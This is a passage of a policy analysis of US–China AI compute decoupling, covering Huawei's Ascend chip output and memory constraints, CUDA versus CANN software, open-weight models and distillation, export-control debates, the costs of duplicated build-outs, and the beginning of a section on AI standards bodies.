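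It is also unclear how many of these machines customers can use. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) describes the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as in large-scale commercial use. At the same conference, Xu told reporters that the training systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, according to ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Both statements can be true if the systems already in use contain the 950PR.

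### Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make

SMIC can probably make enough processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, of which Ascend would need at most 20,000 in the baseline scenario. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026.

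Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip production shows how much of it still depends on foreign memory. The last column gives the number of H100s that would match the chips' computing speed.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
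| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

On these figures, chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the total and 43% of the computing power. The weakest figure is the smuggling estimate, which Epoch AI derived from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

The 950PR lets Huawei work around the shortage. Huawei describes the chip's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. It delivers half as much data per second as the 910C's memory. When a model processes a prompt, it handles all the words together, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. When the model generates an answer,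 the chip must fetch the parameters again for every new word or fragment, and slow memory leaves the processor idle. Huawei therefore saves its HBM for the 950DT.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is the country's main hope for replacing foreign HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the chips performed more like the previous generation. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* argues that China is one product cycle behind in HBM, not a decade, and that CXMT already ships HBM3E equivalents. CXMT's design may be only one cycle behind, but the company can't yet supply an industry while it is still sending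 out samples and discarding most of what it makes.

Huawei is also developing its own HBM. Its researchers will present a design in February 2027 with twice the data connection density of current Korean products, according to Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, which relays a Bloomberg report. But companies often present designs that they are far from manufacturing. Huawei's customers have a more immediate problem, because in November 2026 Huawei was reportedly telling some of them to find their own memory (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

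Bringing the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters does little to ease the limit that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) places on Huawei's output. The 960 has twice the computing speed of the 950 and twice the memory. If Huawei has enough HBM for 200,000 of the older chip, it has enough for 100,000 of the newer one, and the total computing power is the same. Customers benefit from needing fewer chips and links, but Huawei can supply more total computing power only if it puts less memory on each chip or obtains more memory.

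### Four percent of Nvidia

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This matches the high case for Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplied the processing performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. For 2027, the high case assumes 10.1 million Nvidia chips and 4 million from Huawei. In the median case, which halves Huawei's production, its output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

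McGuire considered the high case very aggressive. It started from 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times what the US Commerce Department expected from all of China. But the market researcher IDC later counted about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Epoch AI also estimated 800,000. American officials had badly underestimated Huawei's production. But many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that Huawei can't easily buy again, so the total is weaker evidence of Chinese factories' capacity than it seems.

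The error hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's share at just under 4%. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, and so made neither the 950PR nor any chip with foreign memory, its share would be about 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Its output from Chinese HBM would still grow roughly eightfold in those two years, while Nvidia's output grew fourfold.

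Huawei's share for 2028 is about 3%, rather than 1%, when measured by memory speed, which matters more for answering users. Both measures leave out other companies in each country. McGuire argues that including them would widen the gap, because Google's chips add about a third to Nvidia's computing power, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese designer, would add only an eighth to Huawei's. But IDC's count suggests that Cambricon is too narrow an example, since Huawei supplied only about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. The rest may well have been weaker than Huawei's, though.

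### Rewriting CUDA code for CANN

Most AI developers write their models in a toolkit such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for a chip directly. The toolkit breaks a model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and a small program called a kernel carries out each operation on the chip. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, provides a large collection of well-tuned kernels, along with a compiler and tools for moving data between chips. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018.

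A model that uses only common operations may need few changes to run on an Ascend, because PyTorch can work with either platform. Kernels that a laboratory wrote for itself are much harder to move. Each one cuts a calculation into pieces that fit the chip's fast internal memory and fetches the next piece before the processor runs out of work. Sizes and timing chosen for an Nvidia chip are usually wrong for an Ascend, so engineers have to rewrite the kernel, check that it gives the same results and then tune it. A frontier laboratory may have hundreds of these kernels.

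It was especially awkward to adapt CUDA code for the older Ascends because they applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers. Nvidia's chips run thousands of small threads that can follow different paths through the same program. Huawei added hardware to the 950 that works the same way, even though it took up space on an already smaller die. The 950 can also read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, so a program that needs many short, scattered pieces of data fetches much less unneeded data. Engineers still have to change CUDA code to run it on the 950, but they can keep more of its structure.

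Software can affect performance as much as a generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which an Nvidia rack produced about 1,900 words or word fragments a second per chip with one serving program and 9,200 with another. Huawei's chips therefore probably fall further behind in practice than their specifications suggest.

Developers' habits keep CUDA in place, much as banks' habits kept them on SWIFT. Engineers learn CUDA because employers use it, and employers use it because they can hire those engineers and find most bugs already fixed. A laboratory that moves to CANN has to rewrite its own code, while many of the benefits go to laboratories that switch later, so one with a choice of chips has good reason to wait for others to move first.

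Huawei has tried to make CANN easier to adopt by publishing much of its code, which Xu promised to do by the end of 2025. The shortage of Nvidia chips may help CANN more, because laboratories that can't get enough of them have to use Huawei's Ascend chips intensively and so find faults that Huawei can fix in the software or the next chip. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could make CANN competitive in time, especially because Chinese laboratories tend to share their designs more freely than American ones. For now it judges CANN to be years behind, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

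### Beijing's own barriers, and DeepSeek V4

The Chinese government has also kept out chips that the US government allowed. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and in September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

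McGuire reads China's refusal of the H20 as bargaining, since a country so short of chips had every reason to want them, and Washington did later offer the better H200. Bargaining may explain the H20 refusal, but it explains the data-centre rule less well, because removing installed chips is an expensive way to bargain. The rule makes more sense as a solution to the problem of who moves first, because everyone who uses a publicly funded data centre with only Ascend chips must write for CANN.

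Nvidia says it had 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. IDC put its share at 55% in 2025, with Chinese companies at 41%. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% in the coming years, partly because of pressure to meet up to 80% of demand with domestic chips. Xu claimed in September 2026 that Huawei's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. The claim is plausible, but outselling Nvidia is not very hard when both governments are restricting its sales. Huawei doesn't plan large exports because it can't meet demand at home.

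The separation was still incomplete when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek optimised the model for inference (answering users) on Ascend chips but reportedly did part of the training on Nvidia's. V4 suits the Ascend partly because it uses a number format called MXFP4, which the Ascend 950PR supports, as Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* notes. The format stores each number in 4 bits and gives every group of 32 a shared scale. A trillion parameters fill about 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and 530 in MXFP4, so they fit on five 950PRs instead of sixteen.

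Inference is easier to move to another type of chip than training is. A fairly small group of chips can run a finished model, and if one group fails, another takes over. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips improve the same model for weeks and must keep combining their results, so a faulty link or a slow kernel can hold up all of them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

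A company in DeepSeek's position can therefore keep serving its customers after losing access to Nvidia chips, but its next model may be late. The test of separation will be whether a Chinese laboratory trains a leading model entirely on domestic chips. Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors to do this. Its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years.

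### Why open weights cross the line

An open-weight model is a set of files, so one trained on Nvidia chips in Hangzhou can run on AMD chips in Texas the next day. The chip controls don't affect this because it involves no transfer of hardware.

Users also improve the models they download. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official releases with versions that other developers had trained further for particular tasks. In every size class, the best modified versions matched or beat the originals, and the gains were largest among small models. A laboratory short of compute therefore benefits from development work that others do on their own chips.

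Jin and colleagues also asked whether American policy had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks, which are developers' own copies of a project, on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Around major American policy events, projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around the export controls on chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

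Comparing with American projects controls for worldwide trends, but not for events that mattered mainly in China. Chinese open models were improving quickly in the same years, and the Chinese government had promoted open-source software since at least 2015. A fork also takes one click, so it doesn't prove that anyone used the code. Jin and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as an association.

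Jin and colleagues have more direct evidence on research, where Chinese and American scientists refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in each country use models from both, with a modest preference for their own, and Chinese developers make extensive use of American open models. American patents, however, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models, so patents probably understate the models' commercial use. Alternatively, companies may experiment with Chinese models but build their products on others.

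### Distillation and closing access

Developers across the divide can obtain only a closed model's answers, but they can train their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. A laboratory might send a leading American model 100,000 programming problems, run the programs it gets back, discard those that fail and train its own model on the rest. Its model learns how the American one approaches such problems without the expensive trial and error that produced the skill, and learns most about the kinds of problems the laboratory sent. The laboratory doesn't get the American model's parameters, design or training software, and it still needs a capable base model and chips of its own.

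Anthropic names distillation as one reason Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, along with talent and gaps in export controls. It can see suspicious accounts in its own records, but outsiders can't check them. The claim that Chinese laboratories are distilling American models is easier to believe than any precise estimate of how much it helps them. Distillation can't account for the techniques that DeepSeek developed and published itself, for instance.

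American companies have cut off direct access to their models from China. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic, which already didn't serve China, extended its ban in September 2025 to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. The companies set these rules themselves, and a determined customer could get around them with a foreign address and a reseller.

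In June 2026 a US government directive applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to Fable 5 being shut down for American and allied customers too. Washington can cut off access to a hosted model anywhere within an afternoon, even faster than it can cut off rented chips. Rhodium Group observed that this favours open-weight models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

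Chinese laboratories may publish fewer open models in future. Anthropic says they seem to be keeping their best models to themselves and links this to investors' worries about revenue. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models openly but kept the parameters of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, private. Jin and colleagues, however, found that Z.ai and Moonshot became more open, and they list Moonshot's recent Kimi K3 among the prominent open models. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping also called for open-source development. The move away from open models looks real at some companies but isn't yet general. If it spread, the model layer would move towards a full split without either government passing a new rule.

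### Do the controls hold China back or speed its self-sufficiency?

The case that controls hold China back is strongest in chips. SMIC has no EUV machines because foreign governments won't license them, and Huawei's first generation of chips made mainly in Chinese factories is slower than the one that used Taiwanese dies. Chinese executives also complain about being held back. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

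Supporters of controls also point out that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. They argue that if Beijing was going to spend the money anyway, controls didn't cause the effort and could only have made it harder.

The other side can fairly reply that government money built factories but couldn't make Chinese companies buy worse chips. By its own account, Nvidia still had 95% of the market after most of a decade of industrial policy. The controls gave Huawei customers that it couldn't have won on quality, and those customers now find the faults in CANN and pay for the next generation. Jin and colleagues' results suggest something similar for software and models. The profits of Chinese memory makers are weaker evidence, because the roughly $19.6 billion that CXMT earned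 in the first nine months of 2026 came mainly from ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage.

Part of the dispute is about what self-sufficiency means. Suppose China uses 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10 of them, so it is 10% self-sufficient. Controls then cut imports from 90 units to 10, and domestic makers double their output to 20. China is now 67% self-sufficient, but it has 30 units instead of 100. The controls seem to have backfired if judged by market share, but to have worked if judged by total compute. The real figures are similar, as Chinese makers are gaining share at home while Huawei produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

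It is harder to tell whether export controls bring forward the date when China can make leading chips without help. Total output doesn't settle this, because nobody can observe how much China would have made if it had kept buying from Nvidia. Comparing controlled and uncontrolled equipment would be more useful. Washington restricts most tools for the finest circuits but few of those for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips. Chinese companies have been buying the uncontrolled tools eagerly, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026. The controls are speeding up substitution if Chinese tools gain ground mainly where Washington has cut off supply, but Beijing's policy is the main cause if they gain ground just as quickly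 where imports are legal.

Huawei's production in 2027 will give an earlier indication, since its stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. Epoch AI's forecasts assume that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027. If CXMT does much better than that, with yields near SK Hynix's, the American ban on memory will have delayed China less than the ban's supporters expected. If Huawei's output falls, or holds up only because of smuggled memory, the controls are still limiting the company. Even then, Chinese engineers may have learned enough from the shortage to catch up faster later.

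## What two separate compute build-outs cost

Duplication here means spending that exists because governments bar trade. CXMT, for example, is spending heavily to learn how to make high-bandwidth memory that South Korean factories already sell, and most of that effort would be unnecessary if China could buy the memory. A data centre for users in Shanghai is not duplication, because somebody would build it regardless of who made the chips.

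A rough test is whether the spending would stop if both governments removed their barriers. Much of it would continue. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips even though they can buy Nvidia's, and China's national chip fund predates the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing will probably keep up demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign ones, whatever Washington does.

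According to *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consultancy BCG, China has not let ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, deploy the high-end chips that Washington now allows it to buy. If so, American controls cause only part of the duplication in computing capacity, and Chinese barriers also add to the global cost.

### Where the extra cost comes from

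Developing a chip, its compiler and its library of kernels costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred thousand chips or ten million. China is paying these fixed costs several times over because Huawei has domestic rivals. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and smaller makers such as Iluvatar CoreX and Biren have delivered tens of thousands between them. These companies' chips use different software, number formats and communication systems, so a laboratory can't easily combine them for one training run. Some of this duplication is ordinary competition, but so many small designers probably wouldn't survive if Chinese customers could buy freely from Nvidia.

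Companies that use AI also pay some fixed costs twice. Apple works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere, so it has to maintain two versions.

Low yields raise the cost of each working chip, because the manufacturer pays for the whole wafer however many of its chips work. If 25% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory works, compared with 70% at SK Hynix, CXMT has to produce 2.8 times as much as SK Hynix for each usable stack.

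A shortage of one part can leave the factories for another part idle. McGuire cites a forecast that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacks memory chips. Stockpiled and smuggled memory let it finish about 800,000, but with the stockpile nearly gone, the mismatch between dies and memory could return. Rhodium Group calculates that SMIC's lines could supply dies for 1.2 million to over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on yields and on how much capacity Huawei gives to AI. However, SMIC can make phone processors on the same lines, so a memory shortage wouldn't necessarily leave those lines idle.

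American suppliers have lost customers too. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, by McGuire's account, and losing that much business would normally raise a manufacturer's unit costs. It hasn't had much effect so far because Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that chip supply can't grow fast enough to meet demand and that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. The loss of scale would start to matter if the AI boom slowed and Nvidia had unsold chips.

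### A learning-curve illustration

Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. The following example uses invented numbers and a fall of 20% per doubling. If one supplier that has made 100 units has a unit cost of 1, the formula is:

**unit cost = (cumulative output ÷ 100)^−0.32**

| How 100 units are divided | Unit cost of larger supplier | Unit cost of smaller supplier | Average |
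|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 96 and 4 | 1.01 | 2.82 | 1.09 |
| 80 and 20 | 1.07 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With an 80–20 split, the world pays about 20% more for the same 100 units. Research costs add to that. If each supplier must also spend 10 on design, a single supplier's total is 110, while the two suppliers' total is about 140, or 27% more.

When production is split between two suppliers, the smaller one bears most of the extra cost. Huawei's output of computing power is about 4% of Nvidia's, and at that ratio Huawei's unit cost nearly triples while Nvidia's hardly changes. The world's total cost rises by only 9%, because so few of the units are expensive. If Huawei caught up, China would pay less for each chip, but the world's average cost would rise further because more of the total would come from a supplier that is still learning to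 lower its costs.

The example leaves out that Chinese factories still buy most of their tools abroad and Chinese engineers read foreign research, so they don't have to relearn everything. But it also leaves out that SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, and practice alone won't bring its costs down to TSMC's.

### What each country spends

Lang and colleagues put 2025 capital spending by the top technology companies at over $400 billion in the United States and $63 billion in China. They expect the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Other estimates of the gap vary because they count different companies and kinds of spending. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese counterparts, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will reach nine to one by 2027. Rhodium Group, which looks at AI firms'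 spending on data centres, estimates that the ratio rose from five to one in 2022 and 2023 to ten to one in 2025.

None of these sums measures duplication. McGuire attributes the low Chinese figure mainly to cloud companies being unable to get enough AI chips to fill new data centres. So the barriers make each unit of Chinese compute more expensive but also reduce how much China spends. Without the barriers, Chinese companies would probably spend a lot more, mostly on Nvidia chips. Lang and colleagues put more weight on China's strategy, which has concentrated on getting AI into use rather than on matching the American build-out.

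Spending by China's state chip funds is closer to duplication. The latest fund, Big Fund III, has $47.5 billion, according to Rhodium Group, less than an eighth of what the American companies spent in 2025. It supports the whole chip industry, including toolmakers and factories that have little to do with AI, and some of its projects would have received public money even without decoupling.

The best-known estimate of the cost of full self-sufficiency is much larger. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, includes a hypothetical case in which every region made all the chips it used. That would have required $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion of extra upfront investment and $45 billion to $125 billion a year afterwards, and chip prices would have risen by 35% to 65%.

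That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It covers every kind of chip, and Tom's Hardware noted that it assumed 2019 demand, while the industry expected to need nearly twice the capacity by 2030. It also describes many separate regions. In the learning-curve example, four equal suppliers would raise the average cost by 56% and two by 25%, so a US–China split should cost less than the 2021 scenario. The trade association also used the figure to argue for government incentives to build factories at home, though a high cost of self-sufficiency does not clearly support paying to move production.

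A trillion dollars no longer looks impossible, because American technology companies would spend that much in about 15 months at the rate Lang and colleagues expect for 2026. China's difficulty is that it can't build a lithography industry quickly just by spending money.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was probably running. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks.

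China's total is harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports one analyst's estimate of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, which adds up legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. A colleague based a separate estimate on the work that Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million. The second estimate gives the first only limited support, since the colleague admitted to a lot of guesswork and already knew the first answer.

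Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total closer to 2 million, about a third of it smuggled chips. Its range for smuggling alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented compute may explain much of the difference from ChinaTalk's figure, because a Chinese company can rent chips that an American company owns in a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them, and excludes smuggled chips.

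Estimates of the American lead vary even more:

| Estimate | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Anthropic | About 11 times | Compute each country could use under tighter controls |
| Epoch AI | About 26 times | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Institute for Progress | 31 times | Compute each country would obtain in 2026 with no exports to China or smuggling |
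| Institute for Progress | 21 to 49 times | Compute produced in 2026, depending on the number format |

Anthropic attributes the figure of 11 only to "one study" and doesn't explain the method. The figure may be lower than the others because it includes chips China already has, while the others cover only a single year's supply. A rough calculation supports this. The five American companies' 14 million H100 equivalents plus Nvidia's expected 23 million for 2026 come to 37 million, if all of Nvidia's output is generously counted as American-owned. ChinaTalk's 2.7 million plus Huawei's 880,000 come to 3.6 million, so the ratio is about ten to one. Smuggled and imported chips bought in earlier years would soften the effect of tighter controls at first, then matter less as they aged.

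The two countries look much closer when measured by power capacity. Lang and colleagues put data centre capacity at the end of 2025 at over 50 gigawatts in the United States and 31 in China. But those figures include data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt of Chinese hardware usually does less computing than a gigawatt of American hardware.

### What a unit of compute costs

Chip prices are a poor guide to the cost of compute because two chips with the same price can do very different amounts of work. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, which costs roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes costs $20,000. Cunningham's model estimates how much work the two chips do in practice. Dividing the performance ratios by two, the ratio of the prices, gives a rough comparison of value for money.

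| Measure | Nvidia advantage per chip | Nvidia advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations, on paper | 6.75 times | 3.4 times |
| Memory speed | 2 times | None |
| Answering users | 2.9 to 3.3 times | About 1.5 times |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 times | 4 to 5 times |

Huawei's disadvantage is modest in running trained models for users, which depends heavily on memory speed. It is much larger in training, where faults and delays waste more of a large Ascend cluster's capacity.

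The 950DT's price is the least certain number in this comparison. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, which is only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate. That average includes many cheaper 950PRs, so the 950DT surely costs more, but $20,000 could be too high. At $8,000, answering users would cost less on the 950DT than on the B300, but training would still cost more.

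Prices also include profit, which the buyer pays but which uses up no resources. Nvidia earns a large margin, so the resources that go into a B300 cost much less than $40,000. If Huawei sells closer to cost, comparing prices understates the real waste from using its chips.

Huawei's AI systems use more electricity than Nvidia's, but the extra power costs much less than the hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, draws 559 kilowatts, or 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's system for each unit of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the ratio at 2.6. At the lower ratio, an Nvidia system doing the same work would need about 240 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 320 kilowatts cost about $220,000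 a year, or $1.1 million over five years. The CloudMatrix costs about $8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

ChinaTalk also estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding hardware. But a Chinese operator using 910Cs needs 2.3 times as many megawatts for the same computing, so it pays nearly 40% more than a US operator for the building as well. Cunningham estimates that the newer 950DT uses about as much energy per word as Nvidia's GB300 (the B300 sold as part of a larger system), and about a third as much as the 910C. If that is right, Chinese companies using the 950DT could still save on construction for data centres used to answer users' queries.

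Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to complete the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five. If the chips last five years and cost what Epoch AI assumes, the run would use up about $27 million of the Ascend chips' value, or $5.5 million of the Nvidia chips' value. A large Chinese company can afford the extra $21 million, even several times over for the experiments that precede the run, but it may have more trouble securing 50,000 chips for seven weeks when others need them too.

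### Could a split save money?

Competition between the two countries may make AI cheaper for customers. Lang and colleagues report that in May 2026 Kimi K2.6, then China's top model, cost $1.71 per million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But this gap isn't good evidence that separate hardware lowers prices. The models weren't equally capable, and anyone with suitable chips, including Nvidia's, can host an open-weight model like Kimi K2.6 and compete on price. Chinese laboratories could therefore offer the same competition without a separate chip industry.

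Ordinary memory is a better example. CXMT's share of world capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024, as Korean and American makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory and other kinds ran short. Its chips help buyers because ordinary memory follows common standards, so computer makers can switch suppliers easily. Huawei's Ascend chips are much less useful as a backup for Nvidia's, because customers would have to rewrite software to switch and Huawei can't even supply everyone in China.

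Duplicated capacity is useful because it creates competition, but too much of it can also drive competitors out. Rhodium Group estimates that China made 40% of the world's older types of chip in 2025, up from 32% two years earlier, and warns that the surplus could undercut producers elsewhere. Customers would pay less for a while, but might then depend on one country again.

Scarcity may have encouraged more efficient models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The main constraint was the chips' small memory, so the engineers divided the work among them in six different ways. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which cuts the computation needed for training to about a thirty-third of what using all of them would require. Cunningham finds the account plausible, although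 nobody outside Meituan can verify it, and ranks LongCat below the leading models.

The chip controls probably account for little of this saving. American laboratories also build models that use only some of their parameters at a time, because they too want to save compute. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a better method, its American competitors can apply it to many more chips. Some of the work on LongCat, such as fitting the model into small memories, would be of little use to a company with better hardware. The world benefits from the methods that others can reuse, but that benefit has to be weighed against months of engineering that only the shortage made necessary.

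China may also not need to match the American build-out. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy rather than achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, China can concentrate its computing power on answering users, where Ascend chips compare best. But several Chinese laboratories want to build AGI, and they face the much higher cost of training.

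### How the bill changes with the degree of separation

Under managed interdependence, Chinese companies would pay only a little more than American ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that a cluster of B30As, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip that Donald Trump declined to sell to China, would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal performance. Selling them would also have cut the American lead in compute obtained in 2026 from 31 times to under four times. Supporters of the controls value that lead far more than the savings, and they see raising China's costs as part of the controls' purpose.

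Sales of the H200 would have a smaller effect. According to the Institute for Progress (2026), the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to a million of these chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of China's own production that year. If Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output is right, they would have only slightly more computing power than Huawei's production alone.

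The present partial split costs little by world standards. If all 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 were 950DTs at $20,000 each, they would cost $30 billion. Nvidia chips that could serve as many users would cost about $20 billion, and Nvidia chips that could do as much training would cost about $7 billion. The extra cost would therefore be $10 billion to $23 billion a year, less than 3% of expected American technology spending. If the average Ascend price were $8,000, serving users might cost nothing extra. These estimates leave out much of the cost of new factories and state support for them, which Huawei's prices may not cover. China probably loses more from the work it can't do because it has too few chips.

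A full split would be much more expensive, because Chinese chip factories depend on foreign tools and on the companies that maintain them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to stop servicing controlled machines in China. Rhodium Group warns that lithography and etching tools would then degrade and eventually fail. China would have to replace them, probably with worse machines. Companies on each side would also lose access to the other side's open-weight models, which they now download free, and would have to train replacements.

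A reliable total would require knowing what Huawei's best chips and SMIC's wafers really cost, how much of China's technology spending goes on AI, and, hardest to establish, what China would have spent under open trade. The H200 could provide a partial test of how much each government's policy contributes to the cost. If Beijing let companies such as ByteDance use it freely and orders for Ascend chips collapsed, American controls would have been sustaining much of the duplication. If Beijing kept the H200 out while Washington was willing to license it, China's own policy would account for a growing share of the cost.

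## How safety and technical standards drift apart

A technical standard is an agreed format or protocol that lets products from different makers work together, such as the radio protocol that connects a Chinese phone to a Swedish base station. A safety standard sets out what a developer must test, which results count as too dangerous and who must be told when something goes wrong. Companies usually want common technical standards, because a phone that works on only half the world's networks is worth less. They have less reason to want common safety standards, because a strict rule abroad doesn't affect a company that doesn't sell there. By December 2026, American and Chinese AI products still shared many formats, but the two governments were testing for largely different dangers.

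### Who writes the standards

Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, and each has one vote regardless of the size of its country's industry. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires companies that adopt it to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them and keep records. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two certified laboratories can release very different models.

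Companies write the specifications for mobile networks together through an organisation called 3GPP. They join through one of seven regional bodies, submit proposals and debate them until few members object. In 2016 they disagreed about how 5G should correct errors in a radio signal. Huawei favoured polar codes, while Qualcomm favoured another method. 3GPP adopted Huawei's method for control signals and Qualcomm's for users' data, and 5G phones everywhere now use both.

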